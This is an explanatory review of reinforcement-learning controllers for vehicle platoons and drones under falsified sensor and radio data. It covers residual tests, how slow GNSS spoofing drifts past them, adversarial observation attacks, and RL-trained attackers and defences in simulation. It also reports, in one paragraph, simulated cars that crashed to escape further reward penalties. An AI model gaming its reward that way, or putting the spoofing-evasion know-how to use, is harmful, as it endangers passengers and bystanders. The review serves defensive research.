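# Reinforcement learning control of vehicle platoons and drones under falsified sensor data

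## Platoons, drones and learned controllers

A vehicle platoon is a line of cars or lorries that follow one another closely under automatic control. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board that is flown remotely or steers itself. Both rely on software that reads measurements of position, speed and distance many times a second and turns them into commands for engines, brakes or rotors. Engineers have traditionally written this software as explicit formulas. More recently, researchers have also used reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

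The controller of a platoon or drone relies on sensor readings and radio messages, which an attacker may be able to falsify. False data injection means replacing or altering measurements or messages before the controller uses them. Spoofing means sending a counterfeit signal that a sensor or receiver accepts as real, such as a satellite navigation signal that gives a false position. Either attack could cause a mechanically sound car or drone to crash.

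### Why vehicles follow closely

Engineers usually express the gap between two vehicles as a time headway, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's speed. A gap of 60 metres at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) is a headway of two seconds.

Short headways save road space. One vehicle passes a given point every *h* + *L*/*v* seconds, where *h* is the headway, *L* the vehicle's length and *v* its speed. For five-metre cars at 30 metres per second, a two-second headway lets about 1,660 cars an hour through a lane. Cutting it to 1.2 seconds raises the figure to about 2,630, and 0.6 seconds would allow about 4,700. Real traffic falls well short of these limits. Short headways also save fuel, mainly because the leading vehicle has already set the air moving, which reduces drag on the vehicle close behind. Lorries can save the most because they have large, flat fronts.

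A short headway leaves little margin for delayed braking. Suppose two vehicles travel at the same speed *v* and brake equally hard, but the follower starts braking τ seconds late. The follower travels an extra *v*τ metres before it stops, and it hits the leader unless its headway is longer than τ. A human driver often needs a second or more to react and so cannot safely hold a headway of 0.6 seconds, but a machine can if information about the braking reaches it in time.

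Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed regardless of traffic. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses a radar or camera to measure the gap and relative speed to the car ahead, and slows when that car slows. It can respond only after the car ahead has changed speed, and the delays add up along a line of cars. If each car brakes a little harder than the one in front, light braking at the head of the line can become a full stop further back. Jiang, Choi and Sun (2024), in *Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, cite studies in which ACC cars from several manufacturers failed to bring the traffic benefits researchers had expected.

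Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) supplements the car's own sensors with radio messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment. These messages can carry the leader's speed and acceleration, so a follower can begin to brake while its radar still shows a steady gap. This could make very short headways possible, but it also means that false data can reach the controller through the radio messages as well as the sensors.

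### How a drone steers itself

A typical four-rotor drone carries an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation hundreds of times a second, and a satellite receiver, which gives a position a few times a second. It usually also has a barometer for height and a magnetic compass, and often a camera. No single instrument is enough, because adding up accelerations gives a smooth track that soon drifts from the true position, while satellite positions don't drift but are less frequent and scatter by a metre or more.

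The state estimator is the software that merges these readings into one estimate of position, speed and attitude (the aircraft's orientation in the air). The usual method, the Kalman filter, first predicts the new position from the inertial readings. When a satellite position arrives, the filter moves its prediction part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

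In the simplest case, the gain *K* lies between 0 and 1 and reflects the assumed reliability of each source. If the drone's predicted position is 100 metres along its route, the receiver's reading is 104 metres and *K* is 0.25, the new estimate is 101 metres.

A navigation policy takes this estimate, the destination and any known obstacles, and outputs the next movement, for example as a velocity. A flight controller then calculates the tilt and thrust needed to produce that velocity and sets the four motor speeds. This loop repeats as the drone moves and its sensor readings change. A designer can use RL for the navigation policy alone, or for a single network that sets the motor speeds directly from the estimate. In either design, a false satellite position must pass through the estimator, which is usually conventional software, before it can affect any learned component.

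### A follower trained by reward

*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) explains RL terms as they apply to cars. The state is the true situation on the road. The observation is what the sensors and messages report. It can differ from the state even without an attacker, because sensors have limits. The policy is the trained function that turns an observation into an action, and the reward is a number that scores the result.

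Jiang and colleagues trained a car-following controller that observes, at each step, its own speed and acceleration, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the relative speed. Its action is a correction to the acceleration that a conventional car-following formula calculates. They had tried letting the policy set the whole acceleration, but training often became unstable.

The reward is a weighted sum of three terms. The first is highest near a preferred headway and falls on either side of it. The second penalizes sudden changes in acceleration, which make passengers uncomfortable. The third, for safety, depends on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. This safety term is zero when the time to collision is above four seconds. Below that, it is the natural logarithm of the time to collision divided by four seconds, which becomes steeply more negative as the time approaches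 zero. For example, a follower travelling at 30 metres per second, 36 metres behind a car travelling at 28, has a headway of 1.2 seconds and a time to collision of 18 seconds, so there is no safety penalty. If the car ahead is travelling at only 18 metres per second with the same gap, the time to collision is three seconds and the penalty is about 0.29. At one second, the penalty would be about 1.39.

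The policy, normally a neural network, is trained over many simulated drives. The algorithm adds up the rewards along each drive, giving later ones slightly less weight, and adjusts the numbers inside the policy so that actions which led to higher totals become more likely. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a fuel-saving car-following policy on only four recorded motorway drives, replayed in a one-lane simulator. The network had four layers of 64 units, and training took only about six hours on 90 processors. The policy could command anything from braking at 3 metres per second squared to accelerating at 1.5. A hand-written failsafe overrode it and braked whenever a cautious version of the time to collision fell to six seconds, which at 30 metres per second amounts to a minimum gap of 30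 metres. The failsafe used the same speed and gap readings as the policy.

The reward has to include everything the designers want. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) trained cars in simulation, without falsified sensor data, and began with a reward that penalised only the car's fuel use and acceleration. The cars crashed, because a crash spared them further penalties. Adding a penalty for gaps that were too small or too large did not stop the crashes. They stopped with the third version, which also counted the fuel used by the 24 human-driven vehicles behind and used a longer time horizon.

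### Learned control in use

The best-known road test of learned controllers took place in November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The CIRCLES research consortium put about 100 cars into morning rush-hour traffic to damp stop-and-go waves, which are jams caused by drivers' own braking and accelerating. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) still described the test as believed to be the largest open-road experiment with connected and automated vehicles.

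The cars did not form a platoon. They made up roughly 5% of the ordinary traffic around them and exchanged no messages with one another. A central server sent them target speeds over the mobile telephone network. In each Nissan Rogue, the factory ACC measured the distance to the car ahead and controlled the acceleration. Jang and colleagues report that the learned policy changed only two ACC settings, the maximum speed and the gap, which could be roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. The policy received a flag for whether there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, but not the distance to it. Doing without that measurement allowed the team to equip nearly 100 cars instead of a few. Further rules kept the speed setting between 20 and 73 miles per hour and close to the car's recent average.

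Some of the data that week was wrong even though nobody had tampered with it. The policy was meant to run only on the westbound side, but noise in the satellite positions could make a car stopped in westbound traffic appear to be heading east. After a first fix, some places on the eastbound side still registered as westbound. The server also went down for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. These errors could do only limited harm because the learned part could change only the settings.

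Vanderbilt University's project page, *CIRCLES*, states that a small share of automated vehicles can smooth traffic waves and save fuel for everyone. Jang and colleagues are rightly more cautious. They could not observe the same mornings without their cars, so they compared vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back. The closer vehicles varied less in speed and used less fuel per unit of time, but they also drove more slowly on average, which by itself would account for some of the fuel difference. The result is encouraging evidence of smoothing, but it provides little evidence about close following and none about attacks.

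*Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* reports that the 100 vehicles used various control algorithms, not only RL. The consortium's overview article, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, describes an on-board layer that could hold a learned policy, a model-predictive controller or an explicit formula. Other field trials of learned driving have been smaller. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) mentions, among others, tests on a scaled-down track with a roundabout. A later deployment on Interstate 24, described in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), used RL to set variable speed limits for human drivers rather than to control vehicles directly.

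Learned control of drones has advanced furthest in racing. In 2023 Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions using only its on-board camera and inertial sensor. Its learned policy set the total thrust and the rates of rotation, and a conventional controller translated these into motor commands. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in Abu Dhabi with a network that commanded the motors directly. A race course has known gates and no bystanders, so these wins are little evidence of how learned control would perform on a delivery flight over a town.

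Elsewhere, conventional control still dominates. For CACC, Jiang and colleagues name three widely used methods. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control computes a command from the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. Fuzzy logic control uses graded rules such as "if the gap is rather small, brake gently". Model predictive control repeatedly simulates the next few seconds with a model of the vehicle and picks the best sequence of commands. PX4 and ArduPilot, open-source autopilots found on many civilian drones, use a Kalman filter and nested PID-type loops by default. Demontis and colleagues name Waymo and Tesla as companies that use RL in their self-driving cars, but those cars do not drive in platoons. As of late 2026, learned controllers that rely on radio messages to follow at a very short gap are still at the research stage, mostly in simulation.

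### The warning of 2019 and its sources

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, wrote that self-driving vehicles in a platoon can collide when someone manipulates their observation data, and that terrorists could weaponise drones by commanding them into a crowd or a building. These examples serve as motivation in the paper's introduction. Its theorems concern false cost signals during training, and its worked example is a hydroelectric reservoir.

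The source cited for the platoon claim is Behzadan and Munir's *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). They trained a car in a racing simulator to ram another car whose sensors were working correctly. The experiment had no platoon and no manipulated observations. The attacker used learning, which is different from attacking a learned controller.

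The sentence about drones has no citation. It also describes an attacker commanding drones to crash, and someone who has seized the command link does not need to deceive a sensor. A few lines later, Huang and Zhu give an example closer to falsified sensor data, in which a drone's reward depends on its distance from a destination as measured by satellite positioning. Spoofed positions would then corrupt the reward, but they did not test this example.

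Both claims may still be true, but they are weakly sourced and need evidence from elsewhere. The platoon claim needs experiments that falsify a following vehicle's measurements or messages and record whether it crashes. To show that learning is to blame, the experiments would also have to test a conventional controller on the same false data. The drone claim needs evidence that an attacker can make the drone reach a chosen target, because a crash or a lost aircraft would not show that it can be used as a weapon.

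## How a false measurement becomes a wrong action

A false measurement causes damage only after the vehicle's software turns it into a command. In a car, this can take few steps because a policy may use the measurements directly, as the one Jiang and colleagues trained does with the gap and relative speed. A follower may also have to act on a radio message about braking before its radar can confirm that the car ahead is braking. In a drone, a false satellite position must first pass through the state estimator.

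### From the satellite receiver to the motors

Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, traced how a false measurement becomes a wrong action in a simulated four-rotor drone flying to a goal among other moving aircraft. The policy observes the direction and distance to the goal and to the nearest obstacle, the obstacle's velocity and the drone's own velocity. All of these except the obstacle's velocity depend on the estimator. If the estimated position is too far east, the goal and the obstacle both appear farther west relative to the drone than they are.

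For a small falsification δ, the change in the policy's action is approximately

change in action ≈ *J* × *G* × *K* × δ

Here *K* is the estimator's gain, *G* is the change in the observation per unit change in the estimate, and *J*, the only one of the three that is learned, is how strongly the policy's action responds to the observation (its slope). With a gain of 0.25, a satellite position reading 4 metres too far along the route makes the goal appear 1 metre closer. If the policy cuts its commanded speed by 0.3 metres per second for each metre closer the goal appears, the drone slows by 0.3 metres per second too early.

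The policy's output then goes to a conventional flight controller, which compares the commanded velocity with the estimated velocity. Satellite positions correct both the position and velocity estimates, so the falsification also reaches the motors directly through this controller, bypassing the policy. Panda tested the policy's part of the formula by shifting the estimates in simulation. The formula's predictions were accurate for small shifts and got worse as the shifts grew.

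### The residual test

Estimators usually check a reading before they use it. The residual, which engineers also call the innovation, is the difference between the reading and the estimator's prediction. Honest readings scatter too, so the test measures the residual against the scatter that the estimator expects. For several measurements at once, a common version calculates

*D* = *r*ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *r*

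where *r* lists the residuals and *S* holds their expected variances and correlations. As *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) explains, *D* follows a known curve, the chi-squared distribution, when nobody is tampering with the sensors. An engineer can therefore choose a threshold that honest readings seldom exceed.

For each type of sensor, the PX4 autopilot divides the residual by a limit set as a number of standard deviations. According to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), PX4 ignores a reading when this ratio exceeds 1 and treats a long run of such readings as a sign of spoofing or a fault. If the predicted position is 100 metres along the route and the limit is 6 metres, PX4 accepts a reading of 104 metres, which has a ratio of 0.67, but ignores a reading of 130 metres, which has a ratio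 of 5.

The method can work well against abrupt errors. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* shows the log of a real flight in which outside interference, probably from a radio tower, corrupted the satellite positions and velocities. The drone switched to landing soon after the residuals rose above the failsafe threshold. ArduPilot warns that a high threshold lets a vehicle travel further off course before the failsafe acts, but a low threshold can stop the vehicle unnecessarily in a hard turn or on rough ground.

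Rejecting satellite readings also causes errors, because the inertial estimate drifts without them. If PX4 rejects readings for long enough and has no other source of position, it may reset its position to the satellite reading. The reset helps if the estimate was wrong and the satellite reading is right, but it is dangerous if the satellite signal is false. PX4 has another mode that avoids these resets while other position or velocity data remain available.

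### Why a gradual error can pass

The test compares each reading with a prediction based on the previous estimate. Once a false reading has moved the estimate by a metre, the next prediction starts a metre off, and a slightly larger falsification produces no larger residual than before. The error in the estimate can therefore grow gradually without the test detecting it.

The chi-squared test also becomes less sensitive to steady drift as the measurement interval shrinks, as *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) shows mathematically. Over a short interval *h*, random noise changes the accumulated residual by an amount proportional to √*h*, while a steady drift changes it by an amount proportional to *h*. The test squares the change and divides by *h*, so as the interval shrinks, the noise contributes the same amount but the drift's contribution falls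 towards zero. In the limit, the test measures only the random variation in the residuals. Satellite readings arrive just a few times a second, so a real drone is some way from this limit.

A gradual error can still be detected. Residuals from genuine measurements fall on both sides of zero and tend to cancel when averaged, but a persistent drift does not. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a purpose-built monitor that smooths the residuals. In simulations with ArduPilot software, it detected a slow false drift in all 20 attacked runs at every drift rate tested, with a threshold set to allow 5% false alarms. The monitor analyzed recorded data and is separate from the autopilot's built-in check.

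Even the ordinary threshold restricts an attacker. *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) points out that anyone who wants to stay undetected must keep the test value below it, which limits how far they can change the system's behaviour. The effects of many accepted readings can still add up. Panda bounds the estimation error *e* from one satellite reading to the next:

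next *e* ≤ ρ*e* + *c*

Here ρ is the largest fraction of the old error that can remain after a correction, and *c* is the most that noise and falsification can add in one interval. If ρ is less than 1, the bound on the error approaches *c*/(1 − ρ). With *c* at 0.5 metres and ρ at 0.9, the error could reach 5 metres. The bound assumes that the falsification has a maximum size, so it gives no fixed limit on the error if the falsification keeps growing.

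Panda also proves that, under fairly mild conditions, some small falsification will pass the test and lower the policy's expected reward. The theorem does not give the size of this drop, but in Panda's simulations, spoofing caused collisions in most flights even though residual tests barely distinguished it from normal flight.

### A collision that any controller could have

A car-following example shows how much harm an accepted error can do even when the controller isn't learning. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, use a common rule that sets the desired gap to a fixed standstill distance plus the headway multiplied by the follower's speed. For a follower travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a standstill distance of 2 metres and a headway of 0.6 seconds, the desired gap is 2 + 0.6 × 25 = 17 metres.

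If the sensor overstates the gap by 10 metres, the controller moves the follower closer until the reading is 17 metres, when the true gap is only 7. The leader then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the follower brakes equally hard half a second later. That delay would reduce the gap by 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 metres by the time both cars stopped.

| | Honest sensor | Sensor reads 10 m too long |
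|---|---|---|
| Gap the controller receives | 17 m | 17 m |
| True gap before braking | 17 m | 7 m |
| Gap needed to absorb the delay | 12.5 m | 12.5 m |
| Result | Cars stop 4.5 m apart | Collision |

During the half-second delay, the leader slows by 3 metres per second. After that both cars slow at the same rate, so the follower keeps closing at 3 metres per second. It hits the leader about 2.6 seconds after the leader began to brake, while both are still moving.

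A hand-written formula, a model predictive controller and a learned policy would all crash here if they held the desired gap accurately, so experiments need a conventional controller for comparison. A failsafe that used the same gap reading, like the one on Lichtlé and colleagues' car, would also rely on the false 17 metres.

The number of collisions also doesn't measure their severity. The impact in this example is at a relative speed of about 11 km/h. Suppose instead that the true gap is 17 metres but false data hide the leader's braking completely, so the follower continues at 25 metres per second. It hits the leader after about 2.4 seconds at a relative speed of 14 metres per second, or 51 km/h. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the relative speed, so this one has about 23 times as much, yet an experiment that only counts crashes would record one in each case.

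### A policy acting on the wrong state

The usual mathematical model of RL is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state *s*, the policy π chooses an action *a*, and the system moves to a new state *s*′ with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary ν, which replaces the state with a false one before the policy acts:

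action drawn from π(*a* | ν(*s*)), next state drawn from *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

The policy selects an action based on the falsified state ν(*s*), but the vehicle carries out that action from its true state *s*. In the braking example, the true gap is 7 metres, but the policy acts on a gap of 17 metres. Zhang and colleagues call this setup a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

The model must limit the adversary, who could otherwise feed the policy any observation. In the experiments, the entries of each observation are scaled to comparable ranges, and each false entry may differ from the true one by at most ε. The worst case for a fixed policy can then be calculated. In each state, the adversary picks the permitted observation that leads to the lowest total of immediate and discounted future reward.

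A policy that is optimal with accurate observations can do very badly when they are falsified. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example with three states in which an adversary makes the states look like one another, reducing the optimal policy's reward to zero, while choosing actions at random still earns some reward. They also prove that, under such attacks, there is not always a single policy that is best in every state. Later work has built on their model to train more robust policies.

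*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that the same model covers ordinary sensor noise. The model does not cover a change in the vehicle, such as a heavier load, where the observation is correct but the vehicle responds differently. It fits a sensor connected directly to a policy better than a drone with an estimator, where the readings already accepted affect how far the next one can mislead. Zhang and colleagues leave adversaries that change over time to future work.

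### How wrong actions add up

*Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) contrasts RL with most other machine learning, which makes single predictions. If an image classifier mislabels one photograph, the next is unaffected, but a wrong driving action changes the vehicle's position and speed, and the next decision has to start from there.

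Zhang and colleagues put a ceiling on the total loss:

largest loss ≤ 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × *R* × *D*

*R* is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. *D* is the greatest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted false observation can cause, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. *R* × *D* is multiplied by 182 at γ = 0.9 and by about 19,800 at γ = 0.99. The term (1 − γ) is squared because false observations can change the action at many steps, and each changed action can affect many later rewards.

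The ceiling is very loose for long tasks. At γ = 0.99, two totals of discounted reward can never differ by more than 200*R* anyway, so the formula is informative only when *D* is below about 1%. Its practical use is to identify the quantity to reduce, the change in the policy's action when its observation changes slightly.

### What is particular to learned policies

A simple linear car-following formula multiplies the gap error by a fixed number, so one metre of false gap changes the commanded acceleration by the same amount in every situation until the command reaches its limit. A neural network's slope, which is how much its output changes per unit change in input, varies from one observation to the next and can be very steep in places. According to Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deep networks are sensitive to small input changes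 because of these local slopes and because nonlinear layers amplify the changes.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking robots show the effect clearly. They compared random errors with errors calculated to do the most damage, using the same bound ε for both. The strongest attacks required access to the policy.

| Simulated robot | Reward, honest observations | Reward, random errors | Reward, worst attack |
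|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random errors made little difference, so a policy can pass an ordinary noise test and still fail badly under small errors in certain directions. The experiment did not include a conventional controller for comparison, and it used a walking robot, which falls over more easily than a car.

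A learned policy may also depend heavily on a few of its inputs. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated four-wheeled robot. The robot still reached its goal when injected errors were spread evenly over its readings, but when errors within the same total limit were concentrated on the readings from the front, it ran into hazards and never arrived. A conventional controller can depend just as heavily on one sensor, but an engineer can see that dependence in the controller's formula, whereas finding it in a neural network requires testing.

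Designers often choose a learned controller because it can use additional inputs. *Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID* (2025) compared controllers for a drone that balances a ball, using unfalsified sensor data. The learned controller did worse than a PID controller when both had the same inputs, but improved significantly when it received the full state. An attacker might falsify any extra measurement, although extra measurements can also help expose falsification elsewhere.

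Learned controllers can also behave poorly outside the range of their training data. Lin and colleagues compared a learned policy with model predictive control for adaptive cruise control on a simulated Toyota Prius with unfalsified sensor data. Within the training range and with an accurate vehicle model, the learned policy's cost was only 5.8% above that of a benchmark that optimised the whole drive at once. Its performance fell when the inputs went outside that range, but it did better than model predictive control when the vehicle differed greatly from the model both methods relied on.

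Neither method is better in all of these results, but the weakness outside the training range matters for security. False data can create combinations that almost never occur when the sensors are accurate, such as a measured gap that grows while the measured relative speed shows the cars getting closer. A policy trained only on accurate data has had almost no training on such combinations, so it may not respond sensibly to them.

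Conventional control is also easier to analyze. For a linear controller, engineers can calculate stability margins, which are the amounts of extra delay or amplification the system tolerates before it begins to oscillate out of control. Lin and colleagues describe learned controllers as black boxes that "lack theoretical assurance". For some networks, Zhang and colleagues can calculate a guaranteed limit on how far a bounded observation error changes the action, but that guarantee does not cover the whole drive. Stability margins would not have prevented the braking collision above, because a constant error in the measured gap leaves the system stable at the wrong distance.

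### A policy that sensor noise did not affect

False observations do not always change what a learned policy does. He and Mori (2024) tested a learned driving policy in a racing simulator for their VehicleSec symposium poster, *Robustness of RL-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*. They falsified the car's measured angle and lane position in the direction that made a crash more likely, but the attacks almost never succeeded.

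He and Mori attribute this mainly to the steering, which had only five possible values. A small change in the observation had no effect unless it made the policy select a different value. When they instead altered the action, replacing the chosen steering value with a neighbouring one, the attack succeeded in about 60% of runs under one condition and 78% under another in which they did this more often. Changing the steering could therefore make the car crash, but the false measurements rarely changed it.

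Coarse actions are not a reliable defence. Zhang and colleagues attacked a policy for the video game Pong, which also chooses from a short list of actions. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered the policy's score from the best possible, +21, to the worst, −21. They used the network's gradients to calculate the most damaging change to thousands of pixels, whereas He and Mori added predetermined errors to two kinds of measurement. He and Mori's car withstood this simple falsification, but it might not withstand a calculated attack. They propose testing policies with continuous steering next.

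## Platoons fed false speeds, gaps and accelerations

One vehicle that sends false data by radio can mislead several CACC followers at once. Almost all the evidence about such attacks comes from simulations of conventional controllers. Studies that include learning usually use it to generate the attack or support the defence, while a hand-written formula still sets the acceleration.

### Which false quantity does most harm

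*Attack Impact and Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Platoons* (Kalogiannis, Khodaei and colleagues, 2022) simulated six identical cars on a straight road. The attacker controlled one member of the platoon, so its messages carried valid digital signatures. A signature proves which vehicle sent a message but doesn't show whether the reported speed is true.

They tested four published controllers, none of which learns. All four measure the gap to the car ahead by radar, but they use different data from the radio messages. PATH uses the speed and acceleration of both the leader and the car directly ahead. Ploeg uses only the acceleration of the car ahead. Consensus uses the leader's position and speed, and Flatbed relies mainly on the leader's speed. The table gives the share of simulated attacks that ended in a collision.

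| Controller | False position only | False speed only | False acceleration only | False position with matching speed and acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATH | 0% | 97% | 63% | 100% |
| Ploeg | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Consensus | 100% | 15% | 0% | 50% |
| Flatbed | 0% | 30% | 8% | 100% |

A false value usually does no harm to a controller that doesn't use it. Ploeg never crashed because of a false position or speed alone. Flatbed doesn't use acceleration messages, and its few crashes with false accelerations happened while a new car was joining the platoon, because the joining car uses a different controller during its approach. The paper describes all four controllers as resilient to false positions, but its figures show Consensus crashing every time.

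The most harmful attack falsified the position and adjusted the reported speed and acceleration to match. Averaged over the four controllers, it caused a collision in 88% of cases, against 25% to 36% when the attacker falsified a single quantity. Every controller uses at least one of the three values, and comparing a car's reported position with its reported speed would not detect the attack because the two are consistent. These percentages depend on the simulated attacks and speeds, so they are not the odds of a crash on a real road.

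### Why the leader matters most

In PATH, Consensus and Flatbed platoons, every follower uses the leader's messages directly, while a car further back can mislead at most the car behind it. When the third car gradually falsified its speed during steady driving, only the PATH platoon crashed, in under six seconds and at a relative speed of 27 km/h. When the leader did the same, all three platoons crashed, Flatbed at about 50 km/h. Consensus crashed in every test where the leader sent a false position with matching speed and acceleration, but never when the third car did so.

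A compromised leader does not always do the most damage. A Ploeg follower uses messages only from the car ahead, so a compromised leader can directly mislead only the car behind it, like any other compromised car. When a car was joining a PATH platoon, false speeds from the third car caused slightly harder collisions than false speeds from the leader.

### Why larger gaps are only a partial answer

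A typical CACC formula shows what a false message does to the gap. Vyas and Dey (2025), in *Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks*, use this one:

commanded acceleration = *k*ₚ × *e* + *k*_d × (rate of change of *e*) + reported acceleration of the car ahead

Here *e* is the actual gap minus the desired gap, and *k*ₚ is 0.7 per second squared. Suppose the car ahead drives at a steady speed but its messages contain a positive acceleration. The follower speeds up and closes in until the first term cancels the false acceleration. At that point the gap is too short by the false acceleration divided by *k*ₚ, so every 0.7 metres per second squared of false acceleration shortens the gap by one metre.

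The loss is the same whatever the desired gap. With a standstill distance of 5 metres and a headway of 0.6 seconds, the desired gap is 20 metres at 25 metres per second and 8 metres at 5 metres per second. A loss of 4 metres is a fifth of the first gap and half of the second. A longer gap therefore leaves more room after a given falsification, but a larger falsification can still eliminate it.

The loss also depends on the controller's settings. *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (Boddupalli, Rao and Ray, 2021) uses a formula that reacts much more strongly to gap errors. The same calculation for that formula gives a loss of about 11 centimetres instead of a metre.

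The simulations by Kalogiannis and colleagues fit this reasoning. Consensus keeps a headway of 0.8 seconds, which is about 11 metres at 50 km/h and 33 metres at 150 km/h. When the leader gradually falsified its position during steady driving, the Consensus platoon crashed only at speeds below 100 km/h, but constant false positions caused crashes at all four speeds tested, including 150 km/h. The team also cites earlier experiments in which larger gaps made collisions less likely but did not prevent them all. Larger gaps also reduce a platoon's savings in road space and fuel.

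### Attackers that learn

An attacker can also use RL to find harmful false data. In *Safe eco-cruise control for connected vehicles against trained cyber attacks*, Mihály, Németh and Gáspár (2022) trained such an attack on a string of four simulated cars with conventional controllers. A cloud server calculated an energy-saving speed for each car and sent it over the internet. The attack replaced these speeds, so it falsified a command rather than a sensor reading. Three RL agents each chose the speed sent to one follower, using the true speeds of that car and its neighbours.

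Without an onboard check, the first follower hit the leader in less than ten seconds. In a second test, where the leader copied speeds recorded on the Hollywood Freeway in Los Angeles, they collided in less than five seconds.

The team then added an on-board check that uses camera or radar measurements to limit the speed each car will accept:

highest accepted speed = *aT* + 2*v*ₐ − *v* + 2 × (gap − safe gap) / *T*

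*T* is the check's look-ahead time, *v* is the car's own speed, *v*ₐ is the speed of the car ahead, and *a* is the hardest braking expected from that car, written as a negative number. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second with exactly the safe gap between them, *a* is −3 metres per second squared and *T* is half a second, the limit is 23.5 metres per second, however high a speed the server sends. A similar formula sets a minimum speed to protect the car behind.

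With the check active, the reported simulations had no collisions. This is a fairly demanding test because the agents trained against the check and could have learned a way around it, though one may still exist that they didn't find. The safe gap was two seconds of travel, or 50 metres at 25 metres per second, which is far from close following. The check also depends on an accurate assumption about how hard the car ahead will brake, which the team had to raise from 3 to 10 metres per second squared for the freeway recordings.

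The experiment does not show how much learning helped the attacker, because the paper does not compare the trained attacker with the randomly chosen false speeds used in the same group's earlier work. Trained attackers may be most useful for testing defences. *Reinforcement Learning-based Adversarial Attack Generation Examples in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) proposes a method for generating attacks on simulated platoons so that engineers can test their detectors. The attacking agent needs no equations describing the platoon.

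### Learning how much weight each sensor should get

A defender can use learning to decide which measurements to rely on. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Ferdowsi, Challita and colleagues (2018) studied a car that has four sources for the speed of the car ahead: its own camera, its own radar, a radio message from that car and a roadside sensor. A fixed formula sets the acceleration:

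acceleration = λ × (estimated speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The estimate is a weighted average of the four readings:

estimated speed = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + *w*₃*z*₃ + *w*₄*z*₄, where the weights add up to 1

The learned part of the system chooses only the weights. The attacker can add an error to any reading, up to a limit for each source. The errors are limited because an absurd speed would reveal the attack and because some sources are harder to falsify than others.

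The acceleration formula has no term for the gap, so even a small speed error is serious. If the estimate of the leader's speed is always 0.5 metres per second too high, the follower settles at 0.5 metres per second above the leader's speed, and the gap shrinks by 30 metres a minute. If only the radio message is false and it overstates the speed by 1 metre per second, the gap shrinks by 42 metres a minute when the message has a weight of 0.7, and by 6 metres a minute when it has a weight of 0.1. In the simulation, the message is the most accurate source when nobody falsifies it, so weighting the sources by accuracy alone gives it the most influence.

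Ferdowsi and colleagues treat the contest as a game. At each step, the attacker chooses the errors and the car chooses the weights. The attacker's score is

(actual gap − safe gap)²

and the car's score is the same number with a minus sign. The attacker therefore gains from a gap that is too long, which wastes road space, as well as from one that is too short. In such a game there is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own. Either strategy may involve choosing at random.

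The team could not calculate the equilibrium directly, so they trained two neural networks against each other. Each network received its own past choices and the resulting gap errors, but not its opponent's choices. The networks needed only a short memory because a speed estimate's influence on the car's present speed shrinks by about 10% with each step, to less than a thousandth of its original size after 66 steps, or 6.6 seconds.

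When the attacker falsified only the radio message, the car gave more weight to the other sources, and the gap error grew at first but returned to zero within 100 seconds. When the attacker falsified all four sources, the gap ended up nearly 10 metres from its safe value, about two thirds of a 15-metre gap. Weighting cannot correct this, because averaging four errors in the same direction still gives an error in that direction.

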